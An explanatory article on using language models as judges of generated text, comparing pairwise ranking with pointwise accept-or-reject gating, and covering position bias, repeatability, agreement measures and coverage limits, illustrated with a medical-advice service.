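# Language models as judges of generated text: ranking candidates versus accepting or rejecting them

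## What a judge is asked and what is done with its answer

Developers can use a large language model (LLM) to evaluate generated text, a practice researchers call "LLM-as-a-judge". The developer gives the model (the judge) a prompt, one or more outputs that some system produced for that prompt (the candidates), and instructions for assessing them. The judge returns a verdict, usually without a reference answer to check the candidates against. Developers turned to judges mainly for open-ended writing such as advice, summaries and essays, where a program cannot match an output to an answer key and human reviewers are slow and expensive.

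The field's best-known figure, 85% agreement between OpenAI's GPT-4 and human voters, comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Zheng and colleagues collected answers to 80 two-part questions from six chatbots and asked 58 people, most of them graduate students, to vote on which of two answers was better. GPT-4 judged the same pairs. Two people agreed with each other 81% of the time, and both percentages exclude ties. When Zheng and colleagues counted ties, and treated GPT-4's verdict as a tie if it flipped with the order of the answers, agreement dropped to 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% between people. The result is dated, since far stronger models have replaced GPT-4. It also measures only whether a judge shares people's preferences, and a judge that does can still favour a wrong answer that people happen to like.

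### The question and the decision rule

A service that answers medical questions from the public might draft ten answers to each question. It must then either send one of them or hand the question to a clinician. A judge reads the drafts, and the designer has to decide what to ask the judge and, separately, what to do with its reply. People often treat these as one choice, because "the judge picks the best answer" seems to describe both.

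In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two drafts and picks the better one. In a pointwise verdict, it reads one draft on its own and gives it a score, say from 0 to 10, or a yes or no. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also defines a listwise format, in which the judge ranks a whole set of candidates at once.

The decision rule turns those replies into an action. A ranking orders the candidates and returns the top one, however good or bad it is. Drawing N candidates and returning the top-ranked one is called best-of-N. A gate accepts or rejects each candidate separately, so it can reject all ten. If the judge gives scores, the gate accepts candidates that score at or above a threshold. The service could also draft answers one at a time and send the first that passes, which is first-accepted sampling, known in papers as rejection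 sampling. Returning nothing is abstention, and here it means the clinician gets the question.

Both ranking and gating can use pointwise scores. If the best draft scores 8, a system that ranks drafts sends it, a gate with a threshold of 7 accepts it, and a gate with a threshold of 9 sends the question to the clinician. Even yes/no verdicts can produce a ranking if there are enough of them. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave a judge a weighted checklist for each medical or scientific question, asked for a true/false verdict on each item, and added up the weights of the items that the answer satisfied. The score is this total divided by the sum of the positive weights.

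The form of the question matters even when the rule for using the judge's answer stays the same. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) asked GPT-5 two questions about 7,000 pairs of chatbot answers. When GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, the two scores were equal in 59.8% of pairs, so a ranking based on them would have to be random. When asked directly which answer was better, it declared a tie in only 3.9%. Recovery, the share of the possible gain over a random pick that the judge's choices captured, was 21.1% with scores and 61.2% with comparisons. The pairs included 500 easy ones with a deliberately unhelpful answer, which inflates the recovery figures, and the advantage of comparisons did not always hold in stricter tests with four candidates.

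Zhang and colleagues replaced true/false verdicts with ratings from 0 to 10. This reduced ties between candidates in all eight of their settings but did not make the judge more accurate. With GPT-OSS-20B, the more capable of the two judges, accuracy at deciding whether an answer met a criterion fell in all four settings. A finer scale can therefore help rank candidates without helping to decide which ones to accept.

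Neither choice supplies facts that the judge lacks. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that fits the medical service. Whether a stated dosage matches current prescribing information may depend on documents that are neither in the judge's prompt nor in what it learned in training. The survey covers judges that look up such information, whereas an ordinary judge works only from the text it receives.

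### Why comparisons have no zero point

Suppose the judge compares all 45 pairs among the ten drafts, and one draft wins all nine of its comparisons. The designer then knows which draft to send if the service must send one, but not whether it should send any. All ten drafts could recommend a dangerous dose and still produce the same record of wins.

The standard statistical model of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model, makes the point exact. It gives each candidate *i* a score *u*ᵢ and sets

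P(*i* beats *j*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ)).

The predicted chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two scores. If two drafts score 3 and 2, the higher-scoring one has a 73% chance of winning, and the same is true if they score −3 and −4. Adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction, so comparisons determine the scores only up to a constant. Statisticians fix that constant by convention, for example by making the scores sum to zero (*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model*, 2026).

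The same gap affects reward models, which developers train to give each response a number, usually from human choices between two responses to the same prompt. The output looks like a pointwise score, but *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) warns against reading it as an absolute measure. Its zero point is arbitrary for each prompt, so a threshold that works for one prompt may be far too lax for another.

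A zero point has to come from outside the comparison. Letting the judge declare a tie does not provide one, since two excellent drafts tie and so do two terrible ones. Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, proposed letting human annotators reject everything on offer. They then measure each response *y* against that "outside option":

R(*y*) = log P(annotator chooses *y*) − log P(annotator rejects all).

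A positive value means that annotators are more likely to choose the response than to reject all the candidates. Sorting by R still ranks the responses, and R > 0 now also serves as a test for accepting one. Rho and Lee point out that an earlier dataset, HelpSteer2-Preference, already had a label for cases where neither response was valid, but preprocessing removed those cases before training, along with the information needed to learn when to reject every candidate.

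Many uses of a judge don't need a zero point. To compare two models, a developer can count how often one model's answers beat the other's over many prompts. Best-of-N needs only an order. The survey by You and colleagues also lists reward for reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model to produce outputs that score higher. That reward can be relative too. In the method that Zhang and colleagues used, the model writes eight responses to a question, and training depends on how each one's reward compares with the rest of the group. If all eight are bad but their scores differ, training still pushes the model towards the least bad. Filtering synthetic training data, the remaining use on the survey's list, requires a gate, because a developer who wants clean data has to discard a bad example even if it is the best one for its prompt. The medical service also needs a gate.

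### Counting a gate's errors

A score of 7 out of 10 has no fixed meaning. Zheng and colleagues also expected absolute scores to fluctuate more than pairwise results when the judge model changes, so a threshold that suits one judge may not suit its successor. To find out what a 7 is worth, the designer needs labelled examples. Suppose the service drafts ten answers to each of ten questions. Doctors read all 100 drafts and find 40 acceptable and 60 unacceptable, and the judge scores every draft without access to the labels. Invented counts for three thresholds show how the error measures work:

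| Threshold | Acceptable drafts accepted (of 40) | Unacceptable drafts accepted (of 60) | True acceptance rate | False acceptance rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 38 | 30 | 95% | 50% | 56% |
| 7 | 32 | 12 | 80% | 20% | 73% |
| 9 | 20 | 3 | 50% | 5% | 87% |

The true acceptance rate is the share of acceptable drafts that the gate accepts, 32 of 40 at a threshold of 7. The false acceptance rate is the share of unacceptable drafts that the gate accepts, 12 of 60. Papers usually call these the true positive rate and the false positive rate. Some papers, including one by Zhang and colleagues, report the true negative rate, which is one minus the false acceptance rate.

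Precision is the share of accepted drafts that are acceptable. At a threshold of 7, it is 32 of 44, or 73%. Precision depends on the mix of drafts as well as on the judge. If only 10 of the 100 drafts were acceptable, and the acceptance rates for good and bad drafts stayed the same, the gate would accept 8 good drafts and 18 bad ones. Precision would fall to 31% with no change in the judge. A precision figure in a paper is therefore hard to interpret without the share of good candidates behind it.

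Raising the threshold lowers both acceptance rates. The ROC curve plots the true acceptance rate against the false acceptance rate over all thresholds, and each row of the table is one point on it. A judge that answers only yes or no gives a single point. The further the curve bends above the diagonal, the better the judge's discrimination, meaning how well it separates acceptable from unacceptable candidates whatever the threshold. Discrimination is commonly summarized by the area under the curve, which equals the chance that a random acceptable draft outscores a random unacceptable one, with ties counting half. Joining the table's three points and the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1) with straight lines gives an area of 0.86, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better judge or a better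 question.

A judge can separate good answers from bad ones across a pool of questions and still choose poorly among answers to the same question. Suppose every draft on hay fever is fine and every draft on drug interactions is bad. A judge that only scored hay fever drafts higher would separate the pool perfectly but choose at random among the ten drafts for any one patient. Landesberg found a milder version of this in 5,000 real chatbot prompts with four candidates each. The judge's scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall but only 0.27 within a prompt, and its picks captured 21.0% of the gain that perfect selection would have brought. A designer who plans to rank candidates should test the judge on candidates for the same prompt.

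### Coverage and the problem of choosing

The acceptance rates describe single drafts, but the service also depends on whether each batch of ten contains an acceptable one. Coverage is the probability that at least one of N candidates is correct. If the 40 acceptable drafts are spread across nine of the ten questions and the tenth has none, coverage with ten drafts is 90%. No selection method can do better than that, and if the service always sends the top-ranked draft, the tenth patient will get a bad answer.

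If each independent attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, coverage, the chance that at least one of N attempts succeeds, is 1 − (1 − *p*)^N. At *p* = 0.1, ten attempts give 65% and a hundred give almost 100%. At *p* = 0.01, they give 10% and 63%. Average coverage over many problems rises more slowly than this formula suggests, because the easy problems are soon solved and the very hard ones remain. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, show that if the density of problems near *p* = 0 follows *p*^(α−1), the average failure rate shrinks in proportion to N^−α. With α = 0.5, a hundred times as many attempts cut the failure rate only tenfold. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) reports that, in data from 128 maths problems, the failure rate fell exponentially on each problem but followed a power law on average.

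*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) made selection look like the bottleneck, though with models that are now obsolete. Brown and colleagues drew up to 10,000 samples per problem and measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct sample. On a set of competitive programming problems, the small model Gemma-2B's coverage rose from 0.02% with one sample to 7.1% with 10,000, while eight Pythia models solved none of them with the same number of samples. On the MATH benchmark, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. But a user receives one answer, which had to be chosen by majority vote or with a reward model. Over the same range, the largest improvement any of these methods achieved in the share of problems answered correctly was from 40.50% to 41.41%. Nearly every problem had a correct answer among its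 samples, yet the selection step returned a wrong one for more than half of them. Where a proof checker or unit tests could check each sample, higher coverage led directly to more solved problems.

*On the Limits of Test-Time Compute for Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports that the difference between one attempt and N attempts remains significant even for frontier models on agentic tasks, where a model works through many steps with tools. It also reports that selected answers fall further short of coverage as N grows. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) argues that most deployments have no sound verifier, so coverage is an upper bound on performance that users never see in practice.

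A system can be poor at producing correct answers but decent at picking them out from a set of candidates. In *FineVerify* (2026), GPT-5-mini answered 45.0% of questions in a web-search benchmark correctly in a single attempt. When its pool of candidates contained at least one correct answer, the paper's selection method picked a correct one 80.3% of the time. A builder who measures only final accuracy cannot tell whether to spend money on a better generator or a better judge.

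## Ranking candidates: the procedure and how repeatable it is

### Writing the comparison and swapping the order

To rank its ten drafts by comparison, the medical service needs a prompt that shows the judge the patient's question and two drafts. Guan and Du (2026) published the prompts they used for maths, chess and multiple-choice questions in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection*. Each prompt contains the question, two solutions labelled A and B, and a single criterion, such as which solution has fewer mistakes. The judge writes out its reasoning and ends with a fixed line that names A, B or no preference, so a program can read the verdict. Guan and Du allow "no preference" because forcing a choice between equal solutions would add noise.

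Small changes in a prompt's wording can change which answer wins. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, wrote two prompts with the same meaning and gave each to two small OpenAI models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini, 20 times for each of ten pairs of answers. The majority verdict differed between the prompts in 5 of the 20 combinations of model and answer pair. A test of a judge therefore covers one model with one prompt, and a designer who rewrites the prompt should repeat it.

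The order of the candidates matters too, because a judge can have position bias, a tendency to favour whichever candidate comes first or whichever comes second. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) used four older families of open-weight models as judges and found that 55.4% of verdicts reversed when the two candidates swapped places. Random noise alone cannot produce a rate that high. If a judge picked a given candidate with probability *p* in either order, its two verdicts would disagree with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), which never exceeds 50%.

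Stronger judges change their verdicts much less often when the order of the candidates is swapped. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026. On JudgeBench, a set of 350 items with objectively correct answers, the swap changed 2.0% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's verdicts and 2.2% of Claude Opus 4.6's, compared with 38.0% of GPT-4o-mini's.

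A designer can't correct for position bias by subtracting a fixed amount, because the direction of the bias depends on the texts being compared. In *Pair Difficulty Matters*, Brocai and Becker (2026) asked GPT-5.4-mini to compare school texts for readability and student essays for quality. Among the pairs where its verdict changed with the order, it favoured the first text 97% of the time for readability and 3% of the time for essays. The direction also depends on which model wrote the candidates. In Guan and Du's experiments, GPT-5-mini chose the first of two solutions to competition maths problems 35% of the time when GPT-5.2 had written them and 68% of the time when Qwen3-8B had.

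The usual remedy for order effects is to ask about each pair twice, once in each order, and keep the preference if the two verdicts agree. Studies differ in how they handle disagreements. Zheng and colleagues counted such pairs as ties, which records that the judge could not separate them. Guan and Du picked a winner at random, because each match in a knockout tournament needs a winner. Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, averaged the judge's probabilities across the two orders, so a 90% preference for a draft in one order and 30% in the other would become 60%.

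### Turning comparisons into a ranking

A round robin compares every pair and ranks candidates by their record of wins and losses, a rule known as Copeland's method. A knockout tournament pairs the candidates off, drops the losers and repeats until one remains. Double elimination drops a candidate only after its second loss. A Swiss tournament runs for a fixed number of rounds and pairs candidates with similar records. The table gives the number of judge calls for each format, with every pair judged in both orders.

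| Method | Comparisons for N candidates | Calls, N = 4 | Calls, N = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring each candidate alone | none | 4 | 10 |
| Knockout | N − 1 | 6 | 18 |
| Double elimination | 2N − 2 or 2N − 1 | 12 or 14 | 36 or 38 |
| Swiss | (N/2) × log₂N, with the logarithm rounded up | 8 | 40 |
| Round robin | N(N − 1)/2 | 12 | 90 |

If the service needs a full ranking of the N drafts, not only a winner, a sorting algorithm can produce it with a number of comparisons that grows in proportion to N log N, as *BlitzRank* (2026) notes. But sorting assumes that the comparisons don't contradict each other, which isn't guaranteed.

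The remaining option is to fit the Bradley–Terry scores *u*ᵢ to the results. If *W*ᵢⱼ is the number of times that *i* beat *j*, the fit chooses the scores that maximize

Σ *W*ᵢⱼ ln [1 / (1 + e^−(*u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ))],

where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different candidates. These are the scores that make the observed results most probable. When every pair has met equally often, the fitted order is the same as the order by number of wins, so the fit adds nothing to the choice of a winner. It is useful when some pairs have met more often than others or not at all, because it takes the strength of each candidate's opponents into account. One practical snag is that a draft that wins every comparison has no finite best score, so the software has to add a small penalty on extreme values.

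Now suppose the service has four drafts, A to D, and asks the judge about each of the six pairs four times, twice in each order. That takes 24 calls. In this invented example every pair splits 3–1, and each row shows how often a draft beat each of the others:

| | Beat A | Beat B | Beat C | Beat D | Total wins | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 | 0.27 |
| B | 1 | – | 3 | 3 | 7 | 0.27 |
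| C | 3 | 1 | – | 3 | 7 | 0.27 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | 3 | −0.82 |

By majority, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. These results form a cycle, so no ranking can agree with all three. The round robin ends in a three-way tie. The Bradley–Terry fit also gives A, B and C the same score, so it gives A a 50% chance of beating B, although the judge preferred A three times out of four. It correctly predicts that each of these three drafts has a 75% chance of beating D.

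A knockout tournament hides the problem, because the draw alone decides which answer the patient receives. If A meets B and C meets D in the first round, C wins the tournament. If A meets C and B meets D, B wins. If A meets D and B meets C, A wins. If the service saves calls by comparing every draft with one fixed reference draft, the winner depends on the reference. C does best against A, A against B, and B against C. Xu, Ruis and colleagues found a milder version of this in AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by how often they beat one baseline model. The ranking changed with the choice of baseline, and a round robin with a Bradley–Terry fit matched human rankings more closely.

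More calls would not resolve the cycle. If the judge kept splitting 3–1 over 400 calls per pair, the fit would still give A, B and C equal scores, only with narrower error bars. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, show a related problem when several judges contribute comparisons. The ordinary model treats all judges as equally sensitive to differences in quality. If they are not, the scores are biased, and extra data increases confidence in a wrong ranking. They correct for this by multiplying the score difference *u*ᵢ − *u*ⱼ by a number for each judge. A judge whose number is close to zero chooses almost at random, and its comparisons have little effect on the scores.

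Strict cycles like this one are rare. Brocai and Becker tested six judges on triples of texts from two collections, and the share of triples with a strict cycle rounded to 0.0% every time. Most of the contradictions they found involved ties, with the judge calling A and B equal and B and C equal but preferring A to C. *TrustJudge* (2025) counts this pattern as an inconsistency, but it isn't necessarily a mistake, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. In Guan and Du's experiments, between 89% and 98% of triples were free of contradictions, depending on the criterion and the judge.

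A single bad verdict can still eliminate a good candidate from a knockout. Guan and Du measured the effect on 300 chess problems, using eight answers to each from GPT-5.2. At least one of the eight was correct for 80% of the problems. The knockout returned a correct answer for 70%, double elimination for 72.3% and a full round robin for 75.7%. Guan and Du conclude that the knockout captures most of the available signal, which is fair for a default that needs few comparisons. But the round robin recovered more than half of what the knockout had missed, using four times as many comparisons, and a service that gives medical advice might well find the extra comparisons worthwhile.

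### Asking the same question twice

A judge's verdict can change between runs on the same prompt and drafts, because language models usually choose each word partly at random. For each of 29 pairs of answers, Yagubyan asked the two OpenAI models 50 times which answer was better. A pair's flip rate is the share of runs that disagree with its most common verdict. The average flip rate was 13.6%, and the median was 4% for one judge and 6% for the other. But 28% of pairs had flip rates above 20%, and one reached 56%. A rate above 50% is possible because the judge could also declare a tie.

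These figures come from hard cases and weak judges. Yagubyan deliberately chose pairs of good answers, which the judges rated 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 on average. The order of the answers also varied from run to run, so the flip rate mixes position bias with randomness. *Judging the Judges*, by Shi, Ma and colleagues, measures the two separately, which is more useful to a designer because they have different remedies. Setting the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero reduced Yagubyan's average flip rates to 2.8% and 7.9%. Swapping the order of the answers deals with position bias. Yagubyan also calls the flips "incorrect outcomes", but the study had no correct answers to check them against, so a flip shows only that the judge departed from its own majority verdict.

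Repeating a comparison makes the verdict more consistent but takes more model calls. On average, a majority vote over 11 runs matched the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. Three runs were enough for the steadier half of the pairs, but even 50 did not reliably reach that level for the others.

Brocai and Becker argue that people worry too much about flips, where a judge changes its verdict after the two candidates are swapped. Under the Bradley–Terry model, two candidates of nearly equal quality should each win about half of their comparisons, so a flip between them is expected and does little harm to the ranking. A flip between a very good text and a very bad one is a real error. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, kept its verdict after a swap for only 22% of pairs of school texts, against 78% for GPT-5.4-nano. Yet the two models' rankings of the 200 texts matched the teachers' ranking about equally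 well, with correlations of 0.68 and 0.69. Across judges, the accuracy of the ranking correlated more strongly with consistency on pairs that were far apart in quality (0.90) than with consistency over all pairs (0.56, not statistically significant with only 12 data points).

This is more reassuring for someone ranking 200 school texts than for the medical service, which needs the best of ten drafts of the same answer. The judge may rate those drafts nearly equal even when they differ in a way that matters to the patient, such as a misplaced decimal point in a dose.

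### Agreement with people, and what kappa corrects

Repeatability says nothing about whether the verdicts are right. To find that out, researchers compare a judge's verdicts with human labels, and the simplest measure is the percentage that match. The trouble is that two raters can agree often by luck. Suppose doctors prefer the first of two drafts in 80 of 100 pairs, and a judge also picks the first draft 80% of the time but at random. They will agree on about 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of pairs. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

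κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. In this example, a judge that agreed with the doctors on 84% of pairs would have a kappa of (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5.

Norman and colleagues collected about 541,000 judgments from their 21 judges and computed both raw agreement and kappa. On MT-Bench, the questions that Zheng and colleagues introduced, raw agreement with human experts ranged from 79% to 85% and kappa from 0.38 to 0.51. For every judge, raw agreement was 33 to 41 points higher than kappa.

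Chance agreement, which Norman and colleagues give as the reason for this gap, can't account for all of it. They take chance agreement on MT-Bench to be about one-third, since the possible labels are A, B and tie. At that level, raw agreement of 85% would give a kappa of 0.78, but they report about 0.48. The likely reason is that their raw percentages leave out pairs that people called a tie, while their kappas seem to include them. This is consistent with Zheng and colleagues' figure of 66% for GPT-4 with ties counted, which gives a kappa of 0.49 at the same chance level. In *MindTailor* (2026), a study of chatbots for emotional support, leaving out ties raised agreement by 15 or 16 points for each of three pairs of judges. An agreement figure of 85% therefore overstates how well a judge tracks human opinion, but perhaps half of the overstatement comes from dropping the ties.

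The choice of benchmark matters at least as much. Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa of the 21 judges on MT-Bench but the 20th-highest on JudgeBench, a drop of 15 places (the paper's abstract says 14). This is partly because the judges score so similarly on MT-Bench that a tiny difference moves a model several places, and partly because MT-Bench records which answer people preferred, while JudgeBench records which answer is correct. Three generations of OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, have almost identical kappas on MT-Bench (0.45, 0.45 and 0.46) but improve steadily on JudgeBench (0.31, 0.49 and 0.61), so a designer who cares about correct answers would learn little about these judges from MT-Bench.

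Norman and colleagues also found judges that were highly repeatable but badly biased. They ran each comparison three to five times at temperature zero and measured test–retest reliability, where 1 means the verdicts never change. Qwen 3 8B had the highest score, 0.992, but chose one position about 69% of the time, when an unbiased judge would choose each position half the time. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.988 and chose one position about 62% of the time. A judge that always chose the first candidate would be perfectly repeatable but no more accurate than chance. A judge can also have a consistent bias that swapping the candidates' order doesn't reveal, such as preferring polish to correctness.

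However, high repeatability isn't a warning sign in itself. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.958 with almost no position bias, and had the highest kappa on JudgeBench, 0.88. The study tested judges with their built-in reasoning switched off or cut short, so its figures may understate what the models can do.

### What comparison gains when the aim is one output

*V1* (Singh, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether comparing candidates picks better outputs than scoring them one at a time. Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote eight candidate fixes for each of 300 real software issues from the SWE-bench Lite benchmark. The same model then judged the fixes, seeing only the issue description and the proposed code changes, and could not run anything. Taking the first candidate resolved 26.3% of the issues, taking the one with the highest score resolved 28.3%, and comparing candidates resolved 33.3%. Scoring resolved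 about 6 more issues than taking the first candidate, and comparison resolved about 15 more than scoring.

In both conditions the judge gave ratings from 1 to 10. The difference was that in a comparison it read two candidates together and rated both. The selection method weights each result by the gap between the ratings:

*w* = max(|*r*ᵢ − *r*ⱼ| / 9, τ),

where τ is a small minimum weight. A result of 9 against 3 therefore counts six times as much as 6 against 5. Every candidate first gets a minimum number of comparisons, and the rest of the budget goes to pairs with similar records, as in a Swiss tournament. On one set of programming problems this scheme picked a correct solution 76.3% of the time, against 72.5% when the same number of comparisons went to random pairs. When the aim is to find a single winner, then, close comparisons are worth paying for, even if they matter little to the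 ranking as a whole.

Singh and colleagues attribute the weakness of separate scores to saturation, meaning that too many candidates receive the top score. In one of their examples, the judge gave 12 of 16 programs the maximum score of 10, and the system chose one that was too slow to pass. When the judge compared that program with another side by side, it identified the other's method as faster. With the same budget of 64 model calls for writing and judging combined, a small Qwen model solved about 45% of programming problems with comparisons and 33% with scores, so the advantage of comparison did not come only from using more computation.

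Landesberg got the opposite result with chatbot answers. With four candidates per prompt, a full round robin by GPT-4.1-mini captured 12.3% of the possible gain over a random pick, while scoring each answer separately captured 26.2%. In a pilot with GPT-5 on 40 prompts, the figures were 68.6% and 79.8%. The round robin also used at least twice as many tokens. Position bias may explain part of its shortfall, because it made only six calls for the six pairs and so presented each pair in only one order. The kind of task may also matter, since chatbot answers may lack the specific point of difference that a side-by-side reading often exposes between two programs.

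Guan and Du's results suggest that the judge's criteria matter as much as whether it compares candidates. Their method runs a knockout in which five prompts vote on each match, each with its own criterion, such as logical soundness or factual accuracy. They tested it against two alternatives. The first uses the same criteria but shows the judge one candidate at a time, asks for a yes or no on each criterion, and returns the candidate with the most approvals. The second is a knockout in which the judge is asked only which solution is better, five times per match. The table shows the percentage of problems answered correctly when GPT-5.2 wrote eight candidates and GPT-5-mini judged them. AIME and HMMT are maths competitions, HLE consists of very hard academic questions, and the chess task is to complete a legal move.

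| Selection method | AIME | HMMT | HLE | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 66.0 | 26.9 | 12.0 | 52.7 |
| Yes/no approvals by criterion | 78.0 | 36.6 | 12.7 | 62.0 |
| Knockout, general question | 69.3 | 31.2 | 11.0 | 61.7 |
| Knockout by criterion | 82.7 | 39.8 | 15.0 | 70.0 |

The knockout by criterion beat the approvals, which are a set of specific yes/no questions, in all 15 combinations of task and model that Guan and Du tried. They computed confidence intervals for ten of these, and seven excluded zero. But when the judge compared candidates on a general question instead of specific criteria, the knockout did worse than the approvals in nine of the ten combinations where both results are available.

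This gain requires more computation. With eight candidates and five criteria, approvals take 40 calls, while the knockout takes 70, each containing two solutions. Guan and Du estimate that the knockout uses up to about four times as many input tokens. Its rounds also have to run one after another, so the user waits longer.

The knockout tournament always returns a candidate, as does any ranking that has no step for rejecting them all. GPT-5.2 wrote 16 candidates for each HMMT problem. For 57% of the problems, all 16 were wrong, and the tournament still returned one of them.

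## When the preferred output is wrong or harmful

For most of the HMMT problems in Guan and Du's last test, the tournament returned a wrong answer because all 16 candidates were wrong. A ranking can also return a wrong answer when one of the candidates is right. A patient asking for medical advice would get bad advice in both cases, but a better judge can prevent only the second kind of failure.

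### Two ways to return a bad draft

Suppose a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks the medical service whether ibuprofen is safe for a sore knee. The patient shouldn't take it without asking a doctor, because the two drugs together raise the risk of serious bleeding. The answer in all ten drafts is yes, and only the tenth adds advice to take the tablets with food and to stop if bruises appear. In this example of the least-bad problem, the judge correctly picks the tenth draft as the best, but the patient still receives advice to take ibuprofen.

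Now suppose one draft correctly tells the patient, in two plain sentences, not to combine the drugs and to ask a pharmacist about alternatives. Another draft runs to six tidy paragraphs, states with complete confidence that an occasional ibuprofen does no harm, and includes a timetable for taking it. It gives the patient the permission they were hoping for. If the judge picks the second draft, the cause is a preference for polish over substance.

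If C is coverage and *e* is the chance that the judge picks a bad candidate when a good one is present, then

P(bad output) = (1 − C) + C × *e*.

In the knockout in Guan and Du's chess test, there was no good candidate in 20% of cases (1 − C), and the judge missed a good candidate in another 10% (C × *e*), so even a flawless judge would have removed only a third of the errors. Drawing more candidates reduces 1 − C, but it also makes a polished bad draft more likely to appear.

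### Does comparing drafts side by side favour polish?

Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Comparative Trap* that comparing two outputs directly can lead a language model to favour the one with more superficial appeal, even when it is worse. They liken the model to an interviewer choosing between two engineers. The interviewer may favour the more fluent speaker although the other has stronger technical skills, whereas interviewing each engineer alone would keep attention on the skills the job requires.

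In the test, five judges assessed pairs of responses both by comparing them and by scoring each response separately, with the higher score winning. The pairs came from LLMBar-Adversarial and MT-Bench. In each of LLMBar-Adversarial's 319 pairs, one response follows the instruction and the other looks good but departs from it. MT-Bench supplied 1,131 human judgments of ordinary chatbot answers.

On the adversarial pairs, scoring responses separately was more accurate than comparing them for all five judges, by 1.9 to 16.3 percentage points. GPT-3.5 Turbo picked the right response in only 36% of its comparisons, which is worse than chance, so the surface features must have led it to the wrong one. On the ordinary pairs, comparison was more accurate for four of the five judges.

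The reversal is a little less clear-cut than it seems, because Jeong and colleagues computed the separate scores differently for the two collections. For the adversarial pairs, they averaged the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model gave each one, which produces fractional scores. For MT-Bench, they used the single number the judge wrote. Such scores often tie, as Landesberg found, and a tie can't match a person's preference for one answer. Some of the advantage of comparison on ordinary answers may therefore come from the cruder scores used for MT-Bench.

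Jeong and colleagues asked the judges to write out the strengths and weaknesses of both responses before choosing one, then read 100 explanations that ended in a wrong verdict. In 64 of them, the judge accurately described the weaknesses of the bad response but chose it anyway.

Their remedy, PRePair, has the judge first assess each response without seeing the other. The judge then gets both responses with its two assessments and picks one. This takes one extra call per candidate, but the judge can reuse the assessments in every later comparison, so a round robin of ten drafts in both orders would need 100 calls instead of 90. The table shows the percentage of verdicts that matched the human label.

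| Judge | Adversarial: separate scores | Adversarial: comparison | Adversarial: PRePair | MT-Bench: separate scores | MT-Bench: comparison | MT-Bench: PRePair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52.4 | 36.1 | 54.2 | 51.6 | 60.7 | 61.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | – | 40.8 | 53.6 | – | – | – |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.4 | 48.6 | 70.8 | – | – | – |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1 | 68.0 | 78.1 | 61.7 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
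| GPT-4 | 82.8 | 77.7 | 80.9 | 54.6 | 67.9 | 65.3 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 85.9 | 86.2 | 52.3 | 69.4 | 69.5 |

Jeong and colleagues report that PRePair improves average accuracy on the adversarial pairs by 24.48%. This figure averages relative gains, so a rise from 36.1% to 54.2% counts as 50%. The average gain is about 11 percentage points, and most of it comes from the weak judges. Llama-3.1-8B gained 22 points, while GPT-4o gained 0.3, which is one pair out of 319. GPT-4 and GPT-4o were more accurate when they simply scored each output separately than when they used PRePair. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 and GPT-4o-mini were less accurate with PRePair than with an ordinary comparison.

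A control supports the idea of assessing each response alone, but only for weak judges. When GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the same kind of assessments with both responses in view, it reached only 37.6%. For GPT-4o, seeing both responses made no difference.

The adversarial pairs differ in many ways at once. To isolate the effect of style, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, first recorded which of two MT-Bench answers each judge preferred. They then told another model to rewrite the losing answer to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, but to keep every fact and mistake. They counted a flip if the judge now preferred the rewritten answer.

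Comparisons flipped in about 35% of cases and separate scores in about 9%. The judges were four open-weight models, two small and two large. The gap appeared for every judge and every style, with flip rates of 25.5% to 42.5% for comparisons and 7% to 12% for scores. Larger size did not reduce flipping. Llama 3.3 70B flipped in 37.8% of its comparisons on average, compared with 32.8% for the 3B model. Position bias is unlikely to explain the gap, because each comparison combined both orders.

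MT-Bench has no correct answers to check against, so the original preference may have been the mistaken one, and the 35% should not be read as an error rate. The 9% is also hard to interpret, because a score that responds to almost nothing will rarely flip.

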